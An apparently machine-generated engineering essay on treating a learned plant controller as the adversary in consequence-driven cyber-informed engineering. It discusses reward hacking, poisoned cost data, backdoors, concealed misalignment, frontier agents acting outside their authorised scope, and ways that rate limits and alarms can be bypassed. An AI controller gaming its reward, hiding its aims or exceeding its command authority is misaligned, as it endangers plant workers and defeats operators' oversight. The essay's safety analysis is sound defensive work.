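# Treating a learned controller as the adversary in consequence-driven cyber-informed engineering

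## Consequence-driven engineering, learned controllers and protection layers

Consequence-driven cyber-informed engineering (CCE) is a four-phase method for finding the worst physical events that someone could cause through an organisation's digital systems, and for changing the plant so that digital means alone can no longer cause them. The US Department of Energy's Idaho National Laboratory developed it mainly for utilities and defence installations. Teams that use CCE picture a capable human adversary who has broken in from outside. A learned controller, by contrast, is a trained model that the plant's owner installs on purpose to turn plant measurements into commands or setpoints.

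### Why the laboratory built CCE

The laboratory began studying digital threats to infrastructure in the late 1990s. According to Oberhaus (2025), in *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering*, a history that the laboratory published, its researchers spent years finding and closing vulnerabilities in energy systems before they concluded that nobody could patch them all. They wanted a physical backstop that would limit the damage after the software had failed. CCE started in 2016 with $300,000 of seed money, and Florida Power and Light became the first test case. Oberhaus calls that trial a success but gives no measurements. The figures for uptake are firmer: more than $40 million of federal funding since 2018, more than 35 training and security engagements, and licences to 11 companies. They show that utilities and governments want the method, but they don't measure how many disasters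 it has prevented.

Idaho National Laboratory gave three reasons for CCE when it first outlined the method. An advanced adversary who targets a specific organisation will get in. Ordinary cyber hygiene, such as patching and password rules, repels only attackers with no particular target. Most important, in the laboratory's view, engineers designed critical infrastructure around the ways parts fail and did not consider security.

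Failure analysis starts from a broken part or a human mistake, such as a stuck valve or someone opening the wrong line. A saboteur can cause harm while every component works exactly as its maker intended, by operating the components in an order or at a moment that no designer allowed for. Chuck Forshee, who worked on digital controls at Idaho National Laboratory's Advanced Test Reactor in the early 1990s, recalls in *Restoring Trust*, a chapter of the laboratory's book on CCE, that the safety questions of the time all concerned faults and failures. "We did not consider sabotage," he says. The laboratory later demonstrated the danger in its Aurora test, where a few keystrokes were enough to make a large electric generator tear itself apart.

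Idaho National Laboratory's *Baltavia Substation Power Outage* (2020) describes how, in December 2015, intruders with stolen credentials opened circuit breakers at roughly 53 substations belonging to three Ukrainian distribution companies, using the ordinary functions of the companies' own control platforms. A year later, a second attack in Ukraine cut 200 megawatts of load at a single transmission substation. Investigators afterwards found malware that could locate control devices on a network and issue commands to them, whereas in 2015 a person had worked the controls remotely. Utility crews restored power by hand both times, in under four hours in 2015 and in an hour and a quarter in 2016.

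### Three assumptions about the adversary

A CCE team doesn't spend time on whether an attacker could get in. Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel (2020), in *CCE Phase 1*, the laboratory's guide to the opening phase, set three baseline assumptions:

- **Access achieved.** The adversary already has logical and physical access, including all credentials, firewall permissions and the use of the control systems themselves.
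- **Knowledgeable.** The adversary understands the critical equipment and processes well enough to do harm with them.
- **Well resourced.** The adversary has whatever equipment, engineering expertise and tools the job requires.

Assuming all this at the start lets the team concentrate on impact. Freeman and colleagues steer teams away from the likelihood of an attack, which they take to include the attacker's intent. Phase 1 therefore identifies which events would do the most harm but doesn't estimate how often to expect them. Likelihood comes back in Phase 4, where a team that can't implement every measure may rank them partly by how hard each attack would be and whether anyone has tried it before.

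### The four phases, on one tank

Freeman and colleagues use a liquid storage tank to explain only the last phase, Phase 4. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a small, rugged computer common in industrial plants, runs the pump that fills the tank, and an overfill would be a disaster. The example is simple enough to use for the other three phases too.

Phase 1, consequence prioritization, produces a short list of high-consequence events (HCEs). An HCE is a physical event, achievable through digital means, that would badly damage the organisation's critical function. The team first agrees on which outcomes would be unbearable, such as an outage that costs more than a million dollars to repair. It then collects candidate events, drawing on attacks as well as past human errors, engineering failures and natural disasters. It removes any that digital means could not cause and scores the rest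 for severity. For the tank, the HCE is the overfill.

In Phase 2, system-of-systems analysis, the team describes everything the event depends on, including equipment, software, drawings, suppliers and staff, and where information about each is kept. The team works backwards from the component that must operate wrongly for the event to occur. Here it starts at the pump and goes on to the PLC, the level sensor, the laptop that configures the PLC and the contractor who services it. The team also looks for what the laboratory calls unverified trust, meaning anything the organisation relies on that nobody has checked.

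In Phase 3, consequence-based targeting, the team plans the attack as the adversary would. It produces a set of attack scenarios, each listing the access the adversary needs, the actions at each target, their timing and triggers, and the documents or equipment the adversary would have to obtain first. In one scenario for the tank, the adversary might falsify the level reading at night and leave the pump running. In another, the adversary might rewrite the PLC's program. The team looks for choke points, the places through which every scenario has to pass. The tank has an obvious one, because in every scenario the pump must keep running after the tank is full. Oberhaus describes a much larger study, for a natural gas company, that narrowed thousands of miles of pipeline to a handful of compressor stations and digital assets.

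Phase 4, mitigations and protections, produces the countermeasures, and CCE ranks protections above mitigations. A protection makes it impossible to cause the event by digital means. A mitigation helps staff to detect an attack, respond to it or recover from it, but the adversary may still succeed. For the tank, Freeman and colleagues propose a separate float switch that physically disconnects the pump from its power supply when the liquid rises too far. The switch works equally well against the falsified reading, the rewritten program and a scenario that the team never thought of, because all of them need a running pump. Removing the physical effect by engineering is appealing because the protection doesn't depend on guessing the attacker's route. *Restoring Trust* expresses the same preference in a ranking borrowed from workplace safety, with elimination of the dangerous capability at the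 top and conventional cybersecurity controls at the bottom, as the last line of defence.

Real plants often have no protection as simple as a float switch. In its fictional Baltavia case, Idaho National Laboratory describes an attack that drains a substation's backup batteries unnoticed and then opens its breakers. The laboratory recommends removing remote network access to the battery system and adding separate monitoring off the network. Without these protections, it says, a complete defence is unlikely unless the utility replaces its automated controllers with purely electromechanical devices, and few utilities would want to give up that much automation.

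### Feedback loops, and what changes when the controller is learned

The basic unit of industrial control is the feedback loop, which Lampe and Gold (2025) describe part by part in *Integrating Cyber-Informed Engineering into Process Automation*. For example, steam might heat a closed steel vessel whose walls can safely bear 16 bar of pressure, in a process that needs 10 bar. That desired value is the setpoint, and it comes from an operator or another control loop. A sensor measures the actual pressure. The controller computes an output from the difference between the setpoint and the measured pressure, called the error. The actuator, here a motorised valve on the steam line, carries out that output. The pressure changes and the cycle repeats, often many times a minute.

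A common conventional controller is the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller. Its whole rule fits on one line:

$$u(t) = K_p\left(e(t) + \frac{1}{T_i}\int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau + T_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}\right)$$

Here $u$ is the output to the valve and $e$ is the error. The gain $K_p$ sets how strongly the valve responds to the present error. The integral time $T_i$ governs the response to error that has persisted, and the derivative time $T_d$ governs the response to error that is changing. If the pressure drops to 9 bar and $K_p$ is 20 per cent per bar, the first term alone opens the valve by a further 20 per cent of its travel. Engineers usually add interlocks, which are fixed rules such as "above 13 bar, shut the steam valve". Anyone with the three settings and the list of interlocks can work out on paper what the controller will do with a given history of readings.

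A learned controller can take the same place in the loop, or it can sit one level up and send setpoints to a PID controller underneath. Its rule has the form $u = \pi_\theta(x)$, where $x$ is the list of measurements, $\pi$ is usually a neural network, and $\theta$ is the network's adjustable numbers, which may run to thousands or millions. Training sets these numbers, so nobody writes down the rule that connects a pressure reading to a valve position. Training can use recorded plant data, for example by adjusting $\theta$ until the outputs match what experienced operators did in the same conditions. It can also use a simulator, where the training program tries commands on a simulated vessel, gives each run a score that falls with distance from 10 bar and with steam consumed, and adjusts $\theta$ to raise the score.

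So a learned controller has no written rule to inspect either. An engineer can print every number in the network and compute its output for any single set of readings, but no line of that printout corresponds to "above 13 bar, shut the steam valve", even if the network behaves that way in every test. To find out what it does in an unfamiliar state, someone has to test it in that state, and a plant with dozens of measurements has far too many states to test them all. The difference from conventional systems is partly one of degree, because those also become harder to analyze as the number of interacting loops grows, as Lampe and Gold warn. But an engineer can still understand each conventional loop on its own, and a single large network has no separate loops to read.

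Training can also go wrong in a way that has no real counterpart in PID tuning. Suppose the score in the simulator rewards steady pressure and low steam use but leaves out valve wear. Without any attack or software fault, training may then settle on a controller that constantly moves the valve back and forth, because the score doesn't penalize it.

### The layers under the controller

Plant designers have never relied on the controller alone. Control Engineering's *How to keep process facilities safe* argues that a process plant needs several independent layers of protection because every part eventually fails. The steam-heated vessel has four layers, each with a higher trigger point than the one before.

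**Basic control** keeps the pressure near 10 bar, and a learned controller works in this layer. Under the broad definition in *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), an instrumented control system may also log the plant's state, report it to operators and let them change it. Automation Forum's *Safety measures for a control system* points out that even when nothing is broken, a large enough disturbance can carry the pressure out of the safe region faster than the loop can correct it.

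**Alarms and operators** come next. An alarm at 12 bar does nothing to the process itself, so it only helps if a person notices it, believes it and acts in time. *Layers of Protection* (2002), a safety bulletin from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, describes a vessel whose high-pressure alarm someone had already acknowledged, assuming that a faulty instrument had set it off. The vessel's pressure control system could normally vent to a neighbouring system, but that system was out of service, so only the relief system remained.

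**The safety instrumented system** acts automatically. It has its own sensors, logic and final elements, here a second shut-off valve on the steam line. At 14 bar it closes that valve, whatever position the controller commands for the first one. Designers often fit three sensors and let any two of them decide, so that a single bad reading can neither cause a shutdown nor prevent one. The logic is now often digital, and Lampe and Gold observe that safety functions, too, have come to rely on digital technology. This layer is therefore separate from the controller, but software can still affect it. The degree of separation depends on the plant's wiring and network.

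**Non-programmable protection** is the last layer, and on this vessel it is a spring-loaded relief valve set at 16 bar. A spring holds a disc against an opening in the vessel, and the disc lifts when the pressure pushes harder than the spring. If the disc has an area of 10 square centimetres, 16 bar pushes on it with about 1,600 newtons, so a spring that presses with that force lets the valve open at 16 bar. The valve takes no commands and needs no electricity, but it must be in service and large enough to let steam out as fast as the open steam valve lets it in.

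Plants do take these devices out of service. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *Keep Critical Safeguards Functional* (2019) describes a 1999 explosion at a plant that processed alumina slurry. Operators had put the pressure control system in manual mode so that they could push the slurry through with extra steam before it solidified, and the high-pressure interlock was bypassed for the same reason. Staff had disabled relief valves because they leaked after earlier openings. Then an electrical failure stopped the plant's power but not its steam, the pressure rose unchecked, and a vessel ruptured. The blast and the hot caustic liquid injured 29 people. The layers were independent on the drawings, but one production problem gave the staff a reason to disable all of them.

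In engineering, a demand is an occasion when a protective device has to act. Safeguards like these are typically expected to face less than one real demand a year, according to AIChE, and more frequent activations may point to a fault in the design of the process. That expectation is reasonable for a plant whose upsets are accidental.

### When the controller is the source

The preface to *Countering Cyber Sabotage*, Idaho National Laboratory's book on CCE, describes an adversary who has already spent time inside the network undetected and is preparing to use functions meant only for trusted operators. A learned controller can use such functions from its first day in service. It needs no stolen password, and the operators expect its commands.

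The laboratory's guides don't cover that case. Their assumptions, scenarios and countermeasures all concern intruders. So does Lampe and Gold's account of how a control loop comes under threat, in which an attacker may falsify the inputs, rewrite the controller's algorithm or alter the commands on their way to the actuator. But judging by the effect on the vessel, a learned controller with a bad rule is hard to tell from a conventional one whose algorithm somebody has rewritten, since the steam valve opens in both cases.

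CCE may also be less tied to intruders than its vocabulary suggests. Freeman and colleagues demonstrate how to score an event with an example that involves no attacker. A power interruption during plant commissioning took down the control system, two oil pumps failed to start, and a steam turbine ran down without lubrication, costing $12 million in repairs and $30 million in lost income. They scored the damage as they would have scored sabotage. Phase 3 is harder to carry over, since much of it concerns how an outsider gets in and what they must learn first.

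CCE asks what an intruder could do with the controls. What if the controller itself is the source of the dangerous commands?

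## What it means to treat the controller as the adversary

CCE can cover that case with one change to its starting point. A controller's policy is the rule by which it turns readings into commands. The policy-as-adversary assumption gives the policy the role that CCE normally gives to an intruder. For the analysis, the controller may issue any command its interface allows, in any order and at the worst time. Making this assumption doesn't require believing that the controller is hostile or has aims of any kind. The assumption is deliberately pessimistic, like a bridge designer's assumption that a lorry stands in every lane.

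### A verdict on the plant

If we treat the controller as the adversary, a plant passes if no command history within the controller's authority leads to a high-consequence event. The controller's authority is the set of quantities it can change, and how far, how fast and for how long it can change them.

Let $x_t$ be the state of the plant at step $t$, and let $f$ stand for the plant's physics, so that $x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t)$ when the controller issues command $u_t$. Write $\mathcal{U}$ for all the command histories $u = (u_0, u_1, \ldots)$ that the authority permits, $X_0$ for the conditions in which a history might begin, and $H$ for the states that amount to an HCE. The plant passes if

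$$x_t \notin H \quad \text{for every } x_0 \in X_0,\ \text{every } u \in \mathcal{U}\ \text{and every } t \le T,$$

where $T$ is the period that the analysis covers. The function $f$ includes relief valves and any other protection that the commands can't alter. The set $\mathcal{U}$ includes histories in which a command never arrives, because a valve that stays where it was can do as much damage as one that moves. And the condition is about histories because single commands can mislead. If the steam valve on the vessel swings between shut and open hundreds of times a day, the repeated heating and cooling may eventually crack a weld, although no single swing does any harm.

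In ordinary testing, engineers run the actual policy $\pi_\theta$ from a sample of starting conditions and count how many runs end badly. Suppose that the vessel's steam valve admits 3 tonnes an hour when fully open, and proportionally less when partly open, while the relief valve can vent 2 tonnes an hour. In a thousand simulated days, the learned controller never opens the steam valve beyond 60 per cent, which admits 1.8 tonnes an hour, so it passes every test. The plant still fails when the controller is treated as the adversary, because the controller may then open the valve fully when nothing downstream is drawing steam, and the pressure keeps rising even with the relief valve wide open. (The safety instrumented system would normally shut off the steam before that, but whether an analyst may count on it depends on how separate it is from the controller.) More clean test days would not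 change this result, but a smaller steam valve would.

The pass condition does not depend on the policy $\pi_\theta$, so the verdict still holds after retraining as long as the controller's authority stays the same. This matters for controllers that retrain often. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman et al., 2026) describes one for the chilled-water valves that cool hotel rooms. At two o'clock every night, the software makes up to 10,000 adjustments to the policy, scores the result against recorded Sundays that it kept out of training, and can install the new version between two decisions. If it does, an engineer can learn little about Wednesday's policy by testing Tuesday's. The controller has so far run only in shadow mode, where the software records the commands it would have sent and moves no valves.

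### Where dangerous commands come from

The assumption that the controller is the adversary has to cover five different causes of harmful behaviour: errors in conditions it wasn't trained for, a badly specified reward, corrupted training or inputs, an intruder taking control of it, and misalignment hidden by its good behaviour.

The most common problem is probably plain error in unfamiliar conditions. Ali and colleagues ran into an early form of it while building a simulator to train their first controller. The simulator predicted what a room would do next by finding the seven most similar moments in the building's log. But the old controller had opened the cooling valve whenever a room was hot, so for some rooms the simulator associated an open valve with a hot room and did not reproduce the cooling effect of chilled water. For most rooms, the simulated valve had no effect at all. Policies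 trained from scratch in the simulator also drifted into conditions the log didn't cover. The team added physical rules to the simulator but eventually abandoned it.

Better simulators still differ from the real system. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) analyses a learned controller on the real heating network of a research factory. Its simulator came within about 6 per cent of the measured electricity and gas totals over two days, but several calibrated parameters had reached the limits of their allowed ranges, a sign of errors in the model or the measurements. The controller ran stably on the real network but performed well short of its simulated results. No accident followed, and the building's older rule-based controller would have taken over if the buffer tank's temperature had left its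 limits.

A badly specified reward causes trouble even in familiar conditions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a reward function hackable if training can move from a policy $\pi$ to a policy $\pi'$ that scores higher, $J(\pi') > J(\pi)$, but does worse on what the designers cared about, $J^*(\pi') < J^*(\pi)$. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates flawed scoring rules, which reward valid but unwanted behaviour, from poorly constrained environments, where an agent finds a glitch that lets it skip the task. Ali and colleagues avoided a flawed rule when they considered a bonus for using less energy than a target and set it to zero, because a controller could collect the bonus by keeping the valve closed while the rooms overheated. They anticipated this behaviour and don't report a controller that did it. In a hotel, it would have made guests uncomfortable, but the same bonus on a chemical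 reactor's cooling valve could reward a runaway reaction.

Writing the missing limit into the training doesn't always solve the problem. In *RL2Grid*, Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025) tested standard learning algorithms on simulated power grids designed with grid operators. An agent acts every five minutes for a simulated month, for instance by reconnecting lines at a substation, and has to keep the lines from overloading. Agents trained with explicit penalties for overloaded lines overloaded them more severely than agents trained without the penalties. Marchesini and colleagues suspect that the penalties made the whole task so hard to learn that the agents never became competent. Agents also did worse on larger grids. On a grid of 14 substations, the best agent, helped by a rule of thumb from human operators, kept the grid running for 99 per cent of the month. On grids of 36 and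 118 substations, no agent in the same comparison got beyond 29 per cent. Training was limited to two days, so agents trained with more resources may well do better.

*Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Building Heating Control and Demand-side Flexibility* (2026) describes a milder case. Without a safety filter, which is software that corrects commands before they take effect, the heating controller would have broken the limits that came with offering flexible demand to the electricity grid. The filter kept the controller within those limits but slightly reduced its performance.

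A series of commands can also cause trouble even when each one looks acceptable. Alhazmi (2026), in *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, used general-purpose language models to control setpoints on the Tennessee Eastman process, a widely used simulation of a chemical plant. A program checked every proposed command against fixed limits and tested setpoint changes in a six-hour forward simulation. With a large reasoning allowance, Claude Sonnet 5 kept the plant within its hard limits in all 39 episodes, while the plant's basic control alone failed in 15. With a small allowance, the same model failed once. It misdiagnosed a feed composition fault as a sticking valve and kept correcting setpoints until the liquid level in one vessel reached its interlock, which shut the plant down. The interlock worked, so the result was a lost production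 run, far short of an HCE, but every command in the harmful sequence had passed the check. *OperAItor* (2026), which describes a similar arrangement of language-model agents and validators for chemical plants, also warns that the agents' proposals may violate operating constraints.

Corruption requires a malicious person, though that person may never touch the plant. Huang and Zhu (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning for Linear Quadratic Control is Vulnerable Under Cost Manipulation*, simulated an attack on a program that learns to steer a vehicle from recorded data. Each record includes a cost, a number that rises as the vehicle does worse, and the attacker altered only these numbers. Falsifying the cost data by 2.296 per cent was enough to make the program learn a policy that steers the vehicle into a dangerous position. The attacker had aimed for a stable policy, so a test of stability alone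 would have missed the attack. An attacker can also falsify live inputs. Given a false pressure reading, a sound controller will open the steam valve as it would if the reading were true.

*Artificial Intelligence for Digital Security and Protections* (Sample and Eggers, 2020), a report from the laboratory that developed CCE, lists 19 ways machine learning can fail in nuclear security, including poisoned training data, reward hacking, changed operating conditions and backdoors. A backdoor makes software behave as expected until a particular trigger occurs. The report's example is a system that hangs just when a rapid shutdown is needed.

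CCE's original case is seizure by an intruder, and a learned controller is one more thing an intruder can seize. Concealed misalignment is the most speculative of the five cases. A controller is misaligned if training has left it with an aim that its operators don't share, and the misalignment is concealed if the controller behaves well throughout testing. The idea hardly applies to a small network that positions one valve. It is more plausible for a general-purpose model that supervises a whole plant and might be able to tell a test from live operation. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their frontier agents had acted outside their authorised scope. Sample and Eggers don't list concealed misalignment, but from the control room it would look much like a backdoor, though nobody would have planted it.

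This evidence does not show how often learned controllers behave this way. Constraint violations are fairly well documented in simulators, but clear recent cases of a plant controller gaming its reward are scarce. Real deployments are also rare. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) cites an earlier review in which only 11 per cent of studies of learned building control had reached a real building. It also describes a successful deployment in which a learned controller regulated indoor temperature 68 per cent better than the best rule-based alternative over a two-month cooling season, without using more energy. Learned controllers may typically behave very well, but a CCE team would still need to know about the times when they do not.

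### The controller beside CCE's intruder

CCE's baseline assumptions describe an adversary with access, knowledge and resources. A learned controller has some of each, in different amounts.

| | Intruder, as CCE assumes | Learned controller in service |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Everything, including all credentials and physical access | Only the quantities on its interface, but granted by the owner |
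| Knowledge | Enough understanding of the equipment and process to cause harm | Whatever its data or instructions contain, which may be partial or wrong |
| Resources | Any equipment, expertise and tools that the job requires | Its interface, plus long and uninterrupted time in service |

The knowledge row is the least straightforward. The hotel simulator misrepresented what a cooling valve does, so a controller trained on it would be poor at sabotage. Alhazmi's language models had much better information. Each received a description of the plant's instruments, control loops, operating limits and alarm settings, and could test a command on a simulator before proposing it. Many intruders would need months of spying to collect as much.

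Under the policy-as-adversary assumption, the analyst sets these differences aside and treats the controller as knowing whatever the analyst knows. This overestimates a controller that knows little, but lack of knowledge is a weak safeguard, because a controller can overwhelm a relief valve without understanding it. The controller also has many chances to cause harm. At one decision every five minutes, as in the hotels, it issues 105,120 commands a year, and unlike an intruder, it doesn't have to act before someone discovers it.

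### The argument, and the step that needs repair

One reason to treat a learned controller as the adversary is that tests sample only some conditions and cannot rule out rare commands. The plant also responds to a command in the same way whatever the reason for it, so a worst-case analysis over commands covers every cause at once.

Alhazmi's result of 39 clean episodes out of 39 is a good check on the opening step, and it is weaker evidence than it sounds. If a controller failed in one episode out of every 20, and the episodes were independent, the probability of seeing no failures in 39 episodes would be $0.95^{39}$, or about one in seven. At one failure in a thousand, it would be 96 per cent. The 39 episodes also covered only 13 scenarios, each run with three versions of the measurement noise, so they sampled fewer conditions than the count suggests. More testing helps only slowly because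 there are so many possible histories. The factory controller that Lademann and colleagues describe picks one of three settings for each of four devices every three minutes. That gives 81 combinations per decision and more than $10^{38}$ possible histories in a single hour, although a rule that keeps the factory's two gas engines running for at least three hours at a time removes many of them.

A worst-case analysis avoids this problem only if the analyst can reason about many histories together. That is easy for the vessel, because a fully open valve sets the maximum steam flow in every history, but much harder for a plant with many interacting units. The analysis also relies on $f$, the model of the plant, so a wrong relief capacity in $f$ would produce a wrong conclusion however carefully the analyst treats the commands.

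*Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process* (Koelemij, 2026) gives the clearest statement of the middle step. Koelemij, a consultant with more than 45 years in process automation, points out that an operator's mistake, a software defect, a compromised optimiser and an autonomous AI decision could all start the same runaway reaction, and that the escalation and physical consequence can be identical in each case. His is an opinion article with no data, but the point hardly needs any, because the function $f$ takes the command as an input but not the reason behind it.

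The conclusion doesn't follow as it stands. A worst case over commands covers every cause that affects the plant through those commands, but some causes affect it in other ways.

The hotel system's software limits each valve to a change of 10 percentage points per five-minute cycle, so a valve needs 50 minutes to go from shut to fully open. No policy can get around that limit, even one trained on poor data or with a bad reward. But the limit is code running on the same gateway computer as the learned controller, so an intruder who seizes the gateway could delete the limit and open every valve at once. A worst case that assumes the limit holds therefore covers faults in the policy but not a seized gateway.

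Sensors are another route. If the controller and the high-pressure alarm share one pressure sensor, a false low reading makes the controller open the steam valve and keeps the alarm silent. An analyst who varies only the controller's commands, and counts on the alarm to bring an operator, will miss that the alarm fails too. People are also a route, as Koelemij warns. A system that also gives advice can influence how operators interpret alarms, which maintenance they put off and what they take the plant's limits to be. Its advice might then affect whether somebody takes the relief valve out of service for repair, even if the controller itself can move only one valve.

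Agents with general computer skills widen the problem further. *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents* (2026) had a coding agent write controllers for a simulated fluid flow. Its rules invalidated any attempt to modify the simulator, alter the reward, read hidden variables or bypass the official interface to the actuators. These rules show that the experimenters didn't assume the agent would use only the interface they had given it, though they aren't evidence that the agent tried any of these things.

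The analyst can fix this by redrawing the interface for each cause. For a bad reward, the modelled commands can stop at the rate limit. For a seizure, they have to include everything the gateway can send. For a system that advises people, they have to include whatever those people might reasonably do on its advice. If the analyst keeps widening the interface, the analysis eventually becomes ordinary CCE, with an adversary who has access to everything. Treating the policy as the adversary is a narrower version of the same method, and its soundness depends on how well the analyst draws the interface.

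### Does the assumption prove too much?

The analysis assumes that the controller may do anything within its authority. That limit keeps the list of HCEs from including every disaster, which would give no guidance on what to fix. For example, if the boiler that feeds the steam line can't deliver more than 12 bar, no sequence of valve commands will take the vessel to 16, so overpressure from steam comes off the list without any judgement about the controller. If the list is still long after such events are removed, the owner has probably given the controller more authority than the equipment can absorb, which the owner can act on.

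Still, the assumption overstates what some causes can make the controller do. Huang and Zhu proved that their attacker could never induce certain policies, however the attacker falsified the costs. An analyst worried only about that kind of corruption could justify leaving those policies out. Overstating also has a drawback, since narrower authority usually makes control less useful. In the factory, the designers limited the controller to a few fixed settings to make operation more stable, and Lademann and colleagues note that this also reduced how much it could optimise.

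The objection that the method neglects likelihood is harder to answer completely. Freeman and colleagues set likelihood aside together with the intruder's intent. A learned controller has no such intent to guess at, and engineers can run it a million times in simulation and count its failures. They should do so for frequent failures, since an agent that loses a simulated grid within a week can be ruled out without a worst-case analysis. But HCEs are too rare to turn up in the sample, and the counts describe only the version of the policy that ran. Also, if a policy always issues the same command in the same state, it will repeat a mistake whenever it returns to that state, so a failure rate measured in one period may not hold for the next. A reasonable owner would test first and save the worst-case analysis for controllers that do well.

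The most serious objection is that a faulty policy may do far less damage than a clever saboteur, because the saboteur looks for the worst command while the policy has merely learned something wrong. *Inverting Self-Triggered Control* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) measured a gap of this kind in simulations of three small machines that fall over or drift away without constant correction: an inverted pendulum, a pole balanced on a cart and a quadrotor drone that moves in two dimensions. It tested each machine with four controllers, one conventional and three learned. The attackers could only block the controller's updates for a while, so that the motor kept carrying out the last command it had received. One attacker blocked at fixed intervals, a greedy one blocked whenever a one-step prediction showed the machine becoming less stable, and the third was a neural network trained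 on which blocks lead to a crash.

The learned attacker crashed all 12 pairings of machine and controller in every episode. The simpler attackers sometimes failed, and all of their reported failures were against conventional controllers. The greedy attacker failed in 42 per cent of episodes against the drone's conventional controller, while the periodic attacker failed in 97 per cent against the pendulum's and never crashed the cart's. The learned attacker was also faster against the drone's conventional controller, needing 0.76 seconds of blocking on average compared with the greedy attacker's 2.07 seconds. But on the pendulum it was only about as fast as the greedy attacker, and against two of the drone's learned controllers it was slower than the periodic attacker.

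The objection is partly right, because optimised attackers caused harm more reliably than simple ones, but the simple ones were often enough. Against the six learned controllers on the pendulum and the cart, both simple attackers crashed the machine every time, although one of the cart's controllers dropped its pole unaided in 31 per cent of episodes. On the drone, however, an analyst who tried only the greedy attack would have seen the conventional controller survive two times in five and might have called it fairly robust.

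A faulty policy may also fail systematically, because training is optimisation and tends to push a plant towards whichever limit it can approach with the least penalty. The heating controller in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Building Heating Control and Demand-side Flexibility* saved money by holding rooms near the lower edge of the comfort range. If the score omits a hazard or a limit is set in the wrong place, a policy can steer the plant quite precisely into a dangerous region without anyone intending it. This does not always happen. Alhazmi's best-performing model cut the reactor's feed by about 19 per cent compared with the plant's expert-designed control and kept slightly further from the pressure limit.

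Carrying the attacker study over to process plants takes some care. Its adversary blocks signals and issues no commands of its own, so it is a stand-in for an intruder on the network, and a pendulum falls in about a second while a steam vessel may take many minutes to reach its limit. One of its results carries over better than the crash rates, because it is a fact about the machine. Haroon and colleagues measure how far a machine is from balance with a number $V$. While the updates are blocked, $V$ can grow by at most a factor $G^2$ per step, where $G$ depends on the plant's dynamics, the length of a step and the way $V$ weighs each kind of imbalance. An attacker who wants to push $V$ from its starting value $V_0$ to the crash value $V_{\text{crit}}$ therefore has to block at least

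$$N \ge \frac{\ln(V_{\text{crit}}/V_0)}{2\ln G}$$

steps. For the pendulum $G$ is 1.22 and $V$ has to grow about 27-fold, which gives a minimum of 9 blocked steps, or 0.45 seconds. In the experiment, a single unbroken block took 30 steps to crash 95 per cent of runs. The bound rests on a linear approximation of the pendulum's motion, but within that approximation it holds for a clumsy attacker and a brilliant one alike, and an engineer can calculate it before anyone has trained a controller.

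## What a learned controller can command

The pendulum calculation was possible because the attacker could only block updates. A plant controller can usually do several things, and the analyst has to list them before starting a similar calculation.

### Writing the authority down

On paper, command authority is a list of every quantity that the controller can write, each with a range, a rate and a duration. The list defines the set $\mathcal{U}$ in the pass condition. For quantity $i$ at step $t$, the range and rate limits are

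$$m_i \le u_{i,t} \le M_i \quad\text{and}\quad |u_{i,t+1} - u_{i,t}| \le r_i,$$

where $m_i$ and $M_i$ are the lowest and highest permitted values and $r_i$ is the largest change in one step. A duration limit adds that $u_{i,t}$ may stay above some level $h_i$ for at most $d_i$ steps in a row.

The duration of a command is easy to forget. On the steam-heated vessel, opening the steam valve more than two-thirds lets in steam faster than the relief valve can release it, and at full opening the excess is 1 tonne an hour. An owner who can't fit a smaller valve might permit such openings for only five minutes at a time. The surplus is then at most about 83 kilograms, and the analyst can check whether the vessel has room for it. Without a duration limit, the analyst has to assume that the valve stays open indefinitely.

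Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, published an unusually complete list from real equipment. The team, from DeepMind, Google and the building-management company Trane, ran a learned controller on two chiller plants, which make the cold water for air conditioning. One plant served a university campus and the other a mixed-use commercial building. At one of them, the controller could write 12 quantities every five minutes:

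| Quantity | Permitted values |
|---|---|
| Water temperature setpoint, for each of three chillers | 40 to 52 °F (4 to 11 °C) |
| Chillers running with compressors | 0 to 3 |
| Chillers running in free cooling, when the weather is cold enough | 0 to 3 |
| Free-cooling water temperature | 42 to 52 °F (6 to 11 °C) |
| Cooling towers running | 1 to 3 |
| Cooling tower temperature | 40 to 100 °F (4 to 38 °C) |
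| Condenser water flow | 700 to 5,400 gallons a minute |
| Condenser water pumps running | 1 to 3 |
| Chilled water pumps running | 1 to 3 |
| Chilled water differential pressure | 12.5 to 20 psi |

Taken row by row, this list lets the controller run no chillers of either kind, which would leave the building without cooling. Presumably one of the 59 constraints that the team placed on the commands forbids this. With four values for each continuous range, the constraints cut the possible combinations of commands from about 10 million to about 100,000. The controller's own program applies the constraints, so, like the hotel's rate limit, they restrict what a bad reward can make the controller do. An intruder who takes over the program can bypass them, leaving only the building management system's own checks.

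The list can also change while the policy stays the same. During the experiments, engineers several times altered the software that turned the controller's outputs into raw equipment commands.

### Advice, setpoints and direct commands

A controller's output can reach the plant as advice to an operator, as a setpoint for a conventional controller, or as a direct command to an actuator. Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, draws the same distinction when comparing kinds of AI used in plant control. A faulty policy for the vessel might output its highest possible value whenever a rare combination of readings occurs.

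If the output is a direct valve command, the valve opens fully and the relief valve can't keep up.

If the policy's output is a setpoint limited to between 8 and 12 bar, the highest it can command is 12 bar, and the PID controller underneath will hold the vessel near that pressure, well below the relief valve's 16 bar. The policy can still move the control valve sharply. With a gain of 20 per cent per bar, a jump in setpoint from 8 to 12 bar immediately opens the valve by 80 per cent of its travel. The limits also protect the vessel only if they are set sensibly and the PID loop and its pressure sensor are working. If the setpoint field accepts 20 bar, the PID controller will open the valve to raise the pressure towards 20 bar.

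Advice is the hardest level to bound. The controller may recommend anything, and the operator decides what to do in the plant. A good operator will reject a dangerous recommendation, so in practice this may well be the safest of the three levels. But operators can usually do more than any automatic controller, including switching loops to manual and bypassing interlocks, as the staff of the alumina plant did before the 1999 explosion. If an analyst assumes that operators always comply, an adviser can therefore produce a larger set of command histories than a controller that writes setpoints.

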